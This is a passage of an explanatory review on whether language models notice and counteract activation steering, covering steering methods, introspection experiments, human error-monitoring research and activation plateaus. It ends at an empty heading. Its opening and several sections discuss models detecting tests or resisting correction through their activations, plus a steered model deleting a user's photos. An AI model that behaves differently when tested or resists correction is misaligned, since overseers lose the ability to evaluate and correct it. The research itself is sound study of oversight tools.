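# Whether language models detect and counteract disturbances to their own internal states

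## What does it mean to disturb a model's internal state, and what would count as correcting it?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with a copy of the model can change mid-computation. Researchers do this to find out what a part of the network contributes or to change the model's behavior, for example by making it less toxic or getting it to talk about weddings. More recent work studies how the model responds. Often its behavior shifts in the direction of the change. Sometimes it recovers, and sometimes it writes that something is wrong.

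Safety tests that alter a model's activations usually rest on an unstated assumption that the model cannot detect the change, as Rivera and Africa (2025) observe in *Steering Awareness*. A model that could detect it might behave differently under test than in use. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that if a model counteracts interference with its activations, it is harder to attack or correct through them.

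### How a transformer produces a token

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model converts each token into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Most of this research relies on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In that description, each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, the stream at each position is a vector of 1,600 numbers.

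Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives a weight to each position up to the current one and brings over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. An MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. Its neurons respond to patterns in the stream, and each adds its own vector in proportion to the strength of its response. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer l does this:

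x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program samples a token from them. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the model on the longer text to get the next token.

Before a component reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length, so a change's effect on that component depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream. The program also stores the "keys" and "values" that attention heads use from earlier positions, to avoid computing them again. A disturbance can alter these stored keys and values even where the text stays the same.

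### Adding a vector

The commonest disturbance is activation steering. The researcher picks a layer, takes the activation h there, and replaces it with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The model's weights stay as they were.

The vector v usually comes from contrast. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one from the other. With the result added, a text that began "I hate you because" continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, though. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice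 question, and they differed only in the final answer letter, one matching the behavior of interest and the other its opposite:

v = average over all pairs of [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

with a( ) standing for the activation at the answer letter. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out. A negative α pushes the other way: with a vector for flattery added at strength 2, Llama 2 7B welcomed a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal, and at −2 it advised against the plan. The same kind of subtraction, applied to harmful and harmless requests, gives the refusal direction, on which much of a model's refusing depends.

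To see what steering does, suppose a model's activations hold just two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for household storage. Two prompts about cooking give (4, 1) and (3, 4), and the neutral prompts paired with them give (1, 2) and (2, 3). The differences are (3, −1) and (1, 1), and their average is v = (2, 0). Averaging cancels the variation in storage. Now a user asks how to organize a closet, and the model computes h = (1, 3). If the first number is the logit for "butter" and the second is the logit for "shelf", then "shelf" has a probability of 88% without steering. Steering with α = 2 changes the activation to (1, 3) + 2 × (2, 0) = (5, 3), and "butter" has the 88% probability instead. With α = 0.5 the activation changes to (2, 3), but "shelf" is still the most likely word, at 73%.

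*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) explains that the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and between models, so the same steering coefficient can be a small disturbance in one place and a large one in another. Dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the stream corrects for this. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, uses such a ratio and tests values from 0.3 to 1.5. In the closet example, the ratio at α = 2 is about 1.3, which is a large disturbance. Large disturbances also make the text incoherent. McKenzie and colleagues saw recovery only in a middle range, where steering was strong enough to derail the answer but weak enough to leave the model coherent.

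How long the disturbance lasts also matters, because getting back on topic is harder while the disturbance continues than after it ends. Rivera and Africa add their vector only at the last token of the prompt, while McKenzie and colleagues add theirs at every token the model generates.

### Removing parts, planting words, reading the middle

Ablation removes a component's output and replaces it with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Zeros are the crudest choice because they can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use, so the damage may reflect that unusual state more than the importance of the missing component. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

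Researchers can make more specific changes to an activation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE latent. Many latents have a recognizable meaning, such as "culinary terms", but the labels come from automatic procedures and are often unreliable. If a latent has direction d and is active at strength f, a researcher can steer the model by adding b × d to the activation, for a chosen strength b, or ablate the latent by subtracting f × d from it.

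In a prefill, the experimenter writes the opening of the model's answer, and the model continues from there as though it had written the words itself. The experimenter can therefore give a model a derailed answer to continue without using a steering vector or directly editing its activations.

The logit lens measures the stream at a middle layer by applying the final matrix, the one that produces logits. This gives the token that would come next if the computation stopped there. In the closet example, the lens shows "butter" right after steering, whatever the last layer goes on to produce. The lens gives implausible readings on some models, so failing to find information with it does not prove that the information is missing.

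### Four things that can happen next

Suppose a researcher steers a model toward cooking and still gets a sensible answer about closets. It is tempting to conclude that the model noticed and resisted. There are duller possibilities, and because the residual stream is a sum, they can be pulled apart exactly. At the last layer, the gap between the steered and the unsteered run is

gap = αv + (what later components write when steered − what they write when unsteered)

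The disturbance may fade without any component responding to it. Suppose the later layers add (2, 12) in both runs, so the unsteered stream ends at (3, 15) and the steered one at (7, 15). The gap is still (4, 0), as large as when it was introduced; as Elhage and colleagues put it, added information persists unless another layer deletes it. But the unsteered stream is now much longer, so the gap has gone from 1.3 times its length to about a quarter of it, and "shelf" is easily the top prediction.

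Alternatively, other components may offset the disturbance. Suppose the later layers write (1, 1) in the unsteered run and (−3, 1) in the steered run, and both runs end at (2, 4). We can't distinguish this case from fading by looking at the output alone. Instead, we can compare what each component contributes in the two runs, then rerun the steered model while forcing the later layers to write what they wrote without steering. Here that gives (6, 4), and "butter" returns.

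A model can offset a disturbance without detecting it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the residual stream by reading what is there and writing its negative. Such a component would cancel a vector added by an experimenter along with anything else stored in the same direction.

Self-correction in the text differs because the answer has to go wrong first. If a disturbance faded or was offset before the first word, the model would have nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and started again on probability. The evidence for self-correction is a transcript that leaves the topic and returns while the steering vector is still active, compared with unsteered transcripts that contain no such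 restarts.

A report is a statement about the disturbance itself. "I made a mistake" does not qualify because it is about the answer, not the activations. In the experiments in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a "thought" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. The model must say yes more often when there was an injection than when there was none, because otherwise a model that habitually says yes would pass the test. Naming the injected concept is a further step, which the literature calls identification to distinguish it from detection.

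Each of these outcomes can occur without the others. A disturbance can be readable from a model's activations and change its behavior without the model reporting it. Ferrara injected a direction associated with pain into open-weight models. Just before the models gave their reports, a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The direction also changed behavior. Given the choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a sadness direction. But when asked what had changed, the same model never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Models can also learn to report disturbances without becoming better at resisting them. Rivera and Africa trained models to report injected vectors, and the trained models were easier to steer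 than the originals.

Models can correct errors they failed to notice, even when no vector has been injected. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) studies 2,017 reasoning errors that four open-weight models made on mathematics problems while stating their confidence as they went. The models failed to detect their own errors, but could often recover when Theron inserted an expression of doubt into the text. Doubt inserted after a correct step, however, led them to abandon good reasoning and reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. The inserted doubt triggered revision whether or not the reasoning contained an error.

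### The model reads its own words

The main difficulty in interpreting the results that follow is that steering changes the words a model writes, and those words become part of its input. Once an answer about closets contains a sentence about butter, any competent reader, including an unsteered copy of the model, can see that something has gone wrong. If the steered model then restarts its answer or reports that something odd has happened, it may be responding to the sentence alone.

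This still counts as a correction, and a developer who only wants sensible answers may not care what caused it. But the confound casts doubt on the narrower claim that the model monitors its internal state.

Researchers have found ways to separate what a model detects internally from what it infers by reading its own output. Ferrara takes the steered answer and questions the model about the steering twice, once with the vector re-applied to the transcript and once with the transcript alone. Only a difference between the two replies can be evidence of internal detection. After a strong push along a fear direction, Llama-3.1-8B said in 15 of 120 trials that it had felt a "non-emotional push". It gave the same answer in 20 of 120 trials with the transcript alone, so the 15 reports aren't evidence that it detected the injection.

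In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) remove the clue instead of measuring it. They fix the words of the first exchange in advance, apply the vector only while the model processes those words, and switch it off before asking about an injection. The transcript is then identical with and without steering, and only the stored keys and values differ. Switching the vector off also matters because a vector for "bread" that was still active during the question could make the model say "bread" without detecting the injection.

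Mid-answer self-correction is harder to isolate this way because it follows text that the steering produced. McKenzie and colleagues therefore prefilled an unsteered model's answer with this text to see whether that model would also restart.

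## How do people catch and correct their own errors?

A typist who backspaces over a wrong letter may have felt the wrong finger move or may have seen the letter on the screen. Similarly, a steered model that restarts its answer may have detected the disturbance to its internal state or may have read the mistake in its own output. Psychologists have studied human error correction since the 1960s and have found that people often correct an error before they detect it, and sometimes without detecting it at all.

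### Correction is faster than detection

Much of the evidence comes from simple tasks under time pressure. In the flanker task, participants look at the middle letter in a row and press a left-hand key for H or a right-hand key for S. The other letters may match the middle one (HHHHH) or not (SSHSS). Participants answer more slowly and make more errors when the letters don't match, because the outer letters are assigned to the other key.

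*The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reviews a series of experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt on how people detect and correct their errors. In one, young adults who had pressed the wrong key took about 250 milliseconds to press the right one. They took about 700 milliseconds to press a separate key to report the error, and they caught only 79% of their errors. The detection rate fell to 56% when the next letter appeared 150 milliseconds after the mistake.

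Some corrections come within 20 milliseconds of the error, which is too soon for someone to detect the mistake and then decide to fix it. Rabbitt and colleagues compared choosing a key to a committee vote in which the hand moves on the early votes, but later votes swing the total to the other key. To test this, they varied how long the letters stayed visible. Participants corrected more of their errors when they had longer to look, as one would expect if correction is just the original decision continuing after the hand has moved.

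### Conflict between two responses

Around the time a person presses a wrong key, electrodes on the scalp begin to pick up a negative voltage, which peaks roughly 100 milliseconds later. Researchers call it the error-related negativity, or ERN. Its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

The oldest explanation is that the brain compares the action with the one it intended, and the error-related negativity (ERN) marks a mismatch. This is hard to reconcile with the timing in simulations by Yeung and colleagues, where the ERN begins while the wrong response is still more active than the right one. At that point, there is not yet a correct intention to compare with the action.

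Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, had come to the problem from another direction. Theories of mental control described what control does but not what triggers it, which left control as a homunculus that "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain measures conflict, meaning the simultaneous activation of responses that exclude each other. In a network of units with activations a and connection weights w,

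conflict = −Σ a(i) × a(j) × w(i, j)

summed over pairs of units. The weight between two competing responses is negative because each inhibits the other, so conflict comes out positive when both are active. For two keys it reduces to

conflict = k × a(correct key) × a(wrong key)

where k is a positive constant that reflects the strength of the inhibition, and any activation below zero counts as zero. With k = 1 and invented activations, two trials might run like this:

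| Moment | Correct trial: correct key, wrong key | Conflict | Error trial: correct key, wrong key | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the keypress | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05 |
| At the keypress | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Shortly after | 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.30 |

On the correct trial, the conflict ends soon after the finger moves. On the error trial, it peaks after the response, because the brain keeps processing the letters and the correct response builds up while the wrong one is still active. In the full simulation, the difference in conflict between error and correct trials peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, close to when the ERN peaks.

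The simulation also accounted for other researchers' finding that the ERN was larger after errors on matching rows, which had seemed to contradict the theory because one would expect less conflict on those rows. In the simulation, every letter in a matching row supports the correct key, so after an error the correct response builds up faster and overlaps more with the incorrect one. The theory also implies that a similar signal should appear before the keypress on difficult trials that people answer correctly. Yeung and colleagues found such a signal, with a similar source in the brain, that peaked on average 87 milliseconds before the response.

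They then asked whether conflict alone could detect errors. A rule that raised an alarm whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold caught 75% of errors, with false alarms on 4.5% of correct trials. In 1,000 trials with 90 errors, that amounts to 68 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms were false. Much of this inaccuracy came from conflict left over from before the response, which they removed by waiting a few processing cycles before measuring. When the simulation favored accuracy over speed, the detector could then catch 95% of errors, with fewer than 3% of its alarms false. Rabbitt's participants caught 80% to 95% of their errors when given enough time. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (2022) points out that no part of such a system has to "know" that an error is occurring.

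Whether the brain works this way is less certain. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) lists experiments, in keypress and picture-naming tasks, where the ERN was smaller when conflict was greater. *Evidence for a Role for the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that making the possible responses more alike raised the error rate but left the ERN unchanged, and *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex* attributes activity in that region to time spent on the task. In 2025, *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* tied part of the signal to the end of the wrong response and interpreted it as the brain cancelling the action. A 2023 review, *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, finds evidence for and against the conflict account. Even if the ERN turns out to measure something else, the account still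 shows how little machinery error detection needs.

### Worse than expected

A similar negative signal appears when people learn from a message on the screen that they got something wrong. They may have responded a second earlier, or not at all, so competing responses are a poor explanation. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, propose that the ERN reflects a reward prediction error, which dopamine neurons carry to the anterior cingulate cortex when events turn out worse than expected. Slightly simplified,

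prediction error = reward now + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a participant has learned which button earns a cent for a given picture, and expects to gain 0.8 cents on average. The participant then presses the other button by mistake, and the expectation drops to −0.9. The prediction error at the press is 0 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −1.7. When the one-cent penalty arrives, it adds only −1 + 0 + 0.9 = −0.1, since the participant already expected it. Before any learning, the entire prediction error would have come at the penalty and none at the press.

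So the signal should move from the feedback to the action as people learn. Holroyd and Coles tested this with 15 participants, who had to learn by trial and error which of two buttons went with each picture. For some pictures, one button was always rewarded. For others, the computer rewarded and penalized at random, whichever button the participant pressed. When rewards were random, the ERN was larger after the feedback (4.1 microvolts) than after the press (0.4). When rewards were reliable, it was larger after the press (6.4 microvolts) than after the feedback (1.5), and this difference grew from 2.1 to 7.8 microvolts over a block.

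The fit was worse for pictures that always paid or always cost money regardless of the response, because the simulated signal nearly vanished with learning and the participants' signal did not. Yeung and colleagues add that reward prediction errors don't explain why the same brain region is active on difficult trials that people get right. They also suggest that the two accounts could be compatible, with conflict providing the evidence of an error and a reward signal driving learning from it. Holroyd (2005) later simulated a monitor that uses both internal information about the response and external feedback.

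### Inner and outer loops

Speech is closer than keypresses to what a language model does. In *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech* (1983) and later work, the psycholinguist Willem Levelt argued that speakers check their own speech with the same comprehension system they use to understand other people. In his account, speakers listen to their own voice (the outer loop) and also inspect a speech plan before saying it aloud (the inner loop). His evidence included speakers who cut themselves off after a single consonant, such as the "v" of "vertical" when they meant "horizontal", which is sooner than they could have stopped if they had needed to hear and recognize the error first.

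Researchers can isolate the inner loop by having people recite tongue twisters while white noise keeps them from hearing themselves. They disagree about what the loop consists of. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* defends Levelt's view that speakers check their inner speech with the same system they use to understand other people. The rival view is that speakers detect conflict between competing words or sounds as they prepare them, much as people detect conflict between competing responses in the flanker task.

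Typing allows a cleaner experiment because the experimenter controls the screen. Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, had skilled typists copy words while a program secretly corrected some of their errors before they saw them and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked about their performance, the typists relied on what the screen showed, taking credit for the program's corrections and accepting blame for the errors it had inserted. But their typing slowed after their own errors, including those the program had corrected, and did not slow after inserted ones.

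Logan and Crump concluded that typists have an inner loop that monitors keystrokes and an outer loop that monitors the screen. The typists' reports followed the outer loop, even though the inner loop tracked their finger movements more accurately.

Both manipulations have counterparts in language model research. An inserted error resembles a prefill, so McKenzie and colleagues in effect tested the outer loop alone when they gave derailed text to an unsteered model. An error that the program corrects resembles the fixed transcripts of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, which leave only the inner loop to respond.

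### Correcting without noticing

People who wear prism glasses that shift their view sideways soon learn to adjust their reach. Houde and Jordan looked for the same adjustment in speech. They described the work in *Adaptation in Speech Motor Control*, published it more widely in 1998, and gave a fuller report in *Sensorimotor Adaptation of Speech I* (2002). They built a device that altered a speaker's voice in real time and played it back through headphones. Participants whispered short words containing the vowel in "pep", since whispering reduces the sound that reaches the ear through the bones of the skull. The device gradually shifted the vowel toward the one in "peep" for half of them and toward the one in "pop" for the other half.

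Many speakers changed their pronunciation in the direction opposite to the alteration, so that what they heard moved back toward the intended vowel. The change carried over to words with other consonants, and it persisted when noise blocked the feedback. In a control session without the alteration, pronunciation changed little and in no consistent direction. Some participants compensated almost completely and others barely at all.

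Speakers adapt in this way quickly and largely without awareness, and knowing about the alteration doesn't stop them. Munhall, MacDonald and colleagues (2009) explained the alteration to one group and asked them not to adjust, but the group still compensated as much as speakers who knew nothing about it (*Talkers Alter Vowel Production in Response to Real-Time Formant Perturbation Even When Instructed Not to Compensate*).

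The early brain signal, the ERN, can also occur when people are unaware of their error. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-Related Brain Potentials Are Differentially Related to Awareness of Response Errors*, asked participants to look away from a spot as soon as it appeared. The eyes often jump toward the spot first, then quickly turn back. After each trial, participants said whether they had made an error, and missed many of these slips. The ERN was as large after the slips they missed as after the ones they reported. A later positive wave, the error positivity, was much larger when they noticed the error, and they slowed down on the next trial only after errors they had noticed.

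Yeung and colleagues take the result as support for the conflict account, because participants corrected the unnoticed slips almost every time, and in each correction two incompatible movements compete. They concede that the ERN could instead reflect an emotional reaction the person is unaware of. The ERN is not entirely independent of awareness, since studies with keypresses have found a larger ERN when participants judged that they had answered wrongly. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* treats a later signal, the error positivity, as a measure of how much evidence a person has gathered that an error occurred. It cites findings that the two signals are only weakly correlated from one trial to the next, and reports that time pressure affected the error positivity but had no clear effect on the ERN.

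### Knowing that one was wrong

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) provides terms for describing these results. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a simplified model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back. A student who judges that they haven't learned a chapter is monitoring, and one who decides to reread it is exercising control. These processes are separate, so either can fail while the other works. For example, the student may know that they haven't learned the chapter and still close the book. The scheme doesn't fit Houde and Jordan's speakers well, because they adjusted without needing to judge that anything was wrong.

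*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) shows that, under the simplest theory of confidence, people could never believe that a choice they had just made was wrong. In this first-order account, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. A person who presses left does so because the evidence favors left, so confidence in that choice can't fall below 50%. People could still detect an error if more evidence arrived after the choice, as in Rabbitt's committee.

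Fleming and Daw favor a second-order account, in which confidence draws on a partly separate signal and on the person's own action, which is evidence about the information behind it. Suppose someone whose choices are correct 80% of the time presses left. The press gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of left. If an independent signal then favors right by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 10, so the person should put the chance of having been correct at 29%, and will feel that the press was a mistake.

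*Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2015) bears on this account and reports an experiment unusually similar to activation steering. The researchers applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements, while participants made visual judgments. Pulses aimed at the response that a participant had not chosen lowered confidence in correct answers, but accuracy on the visual task stayed the same.

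People's confidence can track their accuracy without a second-order process, because strong first-order evidence makes them both more accurate and more confident. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a similar problem for language models: a rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector grows too long could be reliable without monitoring the model's state as such.

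Graziano and Kastner (2011), in *Human Consciousness and Its Relationship to Social Neuroscience*, propose that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of the body's position. This model, called an attention schema, would help the brain detect that attention has drifted and redirect it. Graziano is also a coauthor of McKenzie and colleagues' work on steered self-correction in language models, which cites attention schema theory. But an unsteered model will restart an answer after merely reading derailed text, so McKenzie and colleagues call the parallel between the theory and the models' self-correction "suggestive rather than tight."

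### What a disturbed model would have to do

These theories are hard to apply directly to language models. The conflict measure needs responses that exclude each other, and Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a task that defines those responses. Two response keys meet this requirement, but words mostly don't, because "shelf" and "rack" can both have high logits in an answer about closets that is going well. Output probabilities are a poor substitute for response activations because they must sum to one. If the only options are "shelf" and "butter", multiplying their probabilities only measures how undecided the model is.

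A brain keeps processing the letters after the finger has moved, but a transformer finishes its computation for a token before the program samples it, so late evidence can affect only later tokens. A model also doesn't normally receive any reward while it answers a user, so a reward prediction error would have to come from estimates of success that the model acquired in training.

The speech experiments are an imperfect match for steering because they alter what people hear, while steering alters the internal state directly. The magnetic pulses also altered the internal state directly, but those experiments tested people's confidence in a visual judgment, not their ability to recover when a sentence goes wrong. Models have also learned phrases like "wait, I made a mistake" from people who had noticed their mistakes, so these phrases are weaker evidence that the speaker noticed a mistake when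 they come from a model than when they come from a person.

| Theory | What a disturbed language model would have to do to fit it |
|---|---|
| Continued processing (Rabbitt) | Recover more often when more layers or tokens remain after the disturbance, with no separate detection step |
| Comparison with an intention | Keep a representation of the intended answer that survives steering, and respond when the text departs from it |
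| Conflict monitoring (Botvinick and colleagues; Yeung and colleagues) | Activate the intended and the steered continuation together, and change course more often as their overlap grows |
| Reward prediction error (Holroyd and Coles) | Carry an estimate of how well the answer is going that drops when steering derails it, and use the drop to change course |
| Outer loop (Levelt; Logan and Crump) | React to derailed text in the same way with or without the steering vector |
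| Inner loop (Levelt; Logan and Crump) | React to the disturbance before the text goes wrong, or when the text is identical with and without it |
| Monitoring and control (Nelson and Narens) | Form an internal estimate of its own state and use it to steer its behavior, so that blocking either step leaves the other intact |
| Second-order confidence (Fleming and Daw) | Judge its own answer more likely wrong than right, using a signal partly separate from the one that produced the answer |
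| Attention schema (Graziano and Kastner) | Represent where its attention is directed, separately from the attention itself, and use that representation to redirect it |

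## Do small disturbances fade as they pass through the layers?

Rabbitt proposed that people can correct mistakes quickly because the original decision process continues after the hand has moved. Something similar could happen while a language model processes a single token. The layers after a disturbance still receive most of the original information, and processing it may override the disturbance without any component detecting it.

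The first evidence came from GPT-2-small. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activation at the last token of a ten-token text, at an early layer, and turned it toward a random direction while keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the activation had turned about 40 degrees, and then they changed quickly. They call the initial range of little change an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial vector with realistic statistics instead of a real activation, the output began to change almost at once.

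Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. After "The house at the end of the street was very", the model Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet". If the last word is "in" instead of "very", it predicts "a". They took the activations A and B that the two texts produce after the first layer, and ran the rest of the model on

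A + t(B − A)

for values of t from 0 to 1. The output stayed close to that of the first text, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. With two texts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. They concluded that activations fall into stable regions, that texts with similar meanings share a region, and that the output changes sharply only at the boundaries.

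These regions develop during training. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, models with random weights moved almost evenly from one output to the other, but the change became more abrupt as training went on. It was also more abrupt in the larger of the models tested, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although later researchers measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

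### How the layers flatten a disturbance

The growth of the residual stream does not fully explain the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and found that each successive layer made the flat stretches flatter and the jump steeper. Freezing the output of the attention heads at its average over the interpolation hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP layers in the same way removed the plateaus. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without the normalization step, though other parts of that version may have learned to do what normalization does.

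An invented example shows how small disturbances could fade. Let x be the distance an activation has moved from text A (x = 0) toward text B (x = 1), and suppose every layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. A disturbance that moves the activation 30% of the way shrinks to 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and less than 1% after four. A disturbance past the halfway point grows toward text B instead, so 60% becomes 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%. The layers apply the same formula whether or not anyone has interfered, so this system suppresses small disturbances without monitoring anything.

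### Why a network might need error correction

One theory is that language models have to suppress noise because they represent more features than their activations have dimensions. They can fit the extra features by giving each one a direction nearly at right angles to the others, an arrangement called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.05 with each of ten active features, a component that measures that feature may read 0.5 when it is absent, halfway to the value of 1 that would mean it is present.

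*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute logical functions of such features, for example whether two are both present. Each layer passes its interference on to the next, and the error can grow exponentially with depth. The paper's solution is to follow each computing layer with a layer that returns the same features with less interference. A network of width d can then imitate a many-layered logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) eliminates the accumulated error with a different construction.

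These proofs show that a network with error correction can compute in superposition, but not that trained language models do. Hänni and colleagues also assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, which may not be true of real models. They call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for their theory. A model that had just learned to treat similar inputs alike would also have plateaus.

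More specifically, the theory predicts that a network that corrects errors should damp a push in a random direction more than an equally large push along a feature, because noise changes many features slightly while a meaningful change is concentrated in a few. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes toward other real activations than to random pushes, but they later lost confidence in that result because differences in the baselines might explain much of it.

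### Testing whether feature directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a stricter test, which compares feature directions with mixtures of themselves. They rotate an activation a by an angle θ:

a(θ) = cos(θ) × a + sin(θ) × |a| × u

where |a| is the length of a, and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a, pointing toward the direction under test. The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so directions can't differ in their effect merely because some of them lengthen the activation.

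In the main experiment, they rotate the activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They then measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer has moved from its undisturbed value, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum distance that the less effective direction produces, so that both directions reach it.

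They then mix the two directions:

u(φ) = cos(φ) × u1 + sin(φ) × u2

At φ = 0° this is the first direction alone, at 90° the second, and at 45° an equal mixture. If θ1 and θ2 are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, the angles for the mixtures closely follow a curve called a superellipse:

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ1)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ2)^p = 1

The exponent p measures how much the model singles out the pure directions. Suppose that both break the plateau at the same angle θ1. For an equal mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and the equation becomes

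sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin θ1

With p = 2, the factor in front of sin θ1 is 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions. For a pair of directions representing wealth and gender, p is 2.4 and the factor is 1.06, so if the pure directions break the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 32°. With a very large p, the mixture would break it at 45°, because it would have an effect only when one of its two parts was large enough on its own.

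An exponent of 2 is too low for the error correction the theory describes. At p = 2, the sensitivity to an equal mixture of two features is the average of the sensitivities to each feature alone. If these are 4 and 1, the sensitivity to the mixture is 2.5, so the model responds more to the mixture than to the second feature. If they are equal, the model is as sensitive to every mixture as to the features themselves, so sensitivity doesn't distinguish features from mixtures. Superposition also requires a model to single out more directions than it has dimensions, which is impossible at p = 2.

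| Type of direction | How the researchers obtain it | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| SAE latent | Most active latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | Search for the directions that change later layers most | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
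| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| PCA | Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | Drawn at random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

The random differences are the strictest control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a common concept. The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Aya families. The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and several changes to layers, thresholds and measures. It fell from about 2.4 to 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones.

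The measured exponents may be too low, since a contrastive direction only approximates whatever feature the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for those features and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions moderately misaligned with them. But a high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

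Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might have another cause, such as a mechanism that returns stray activations to the normal region. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that synthetic activations assembled from SAE latents had weaker plateaus than real ones, even when the two matched in how often the latents occur and how much the latents overlap. Robustness therefore seems to depend on more than having a plausible set of features.

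### What happens to an injected vector

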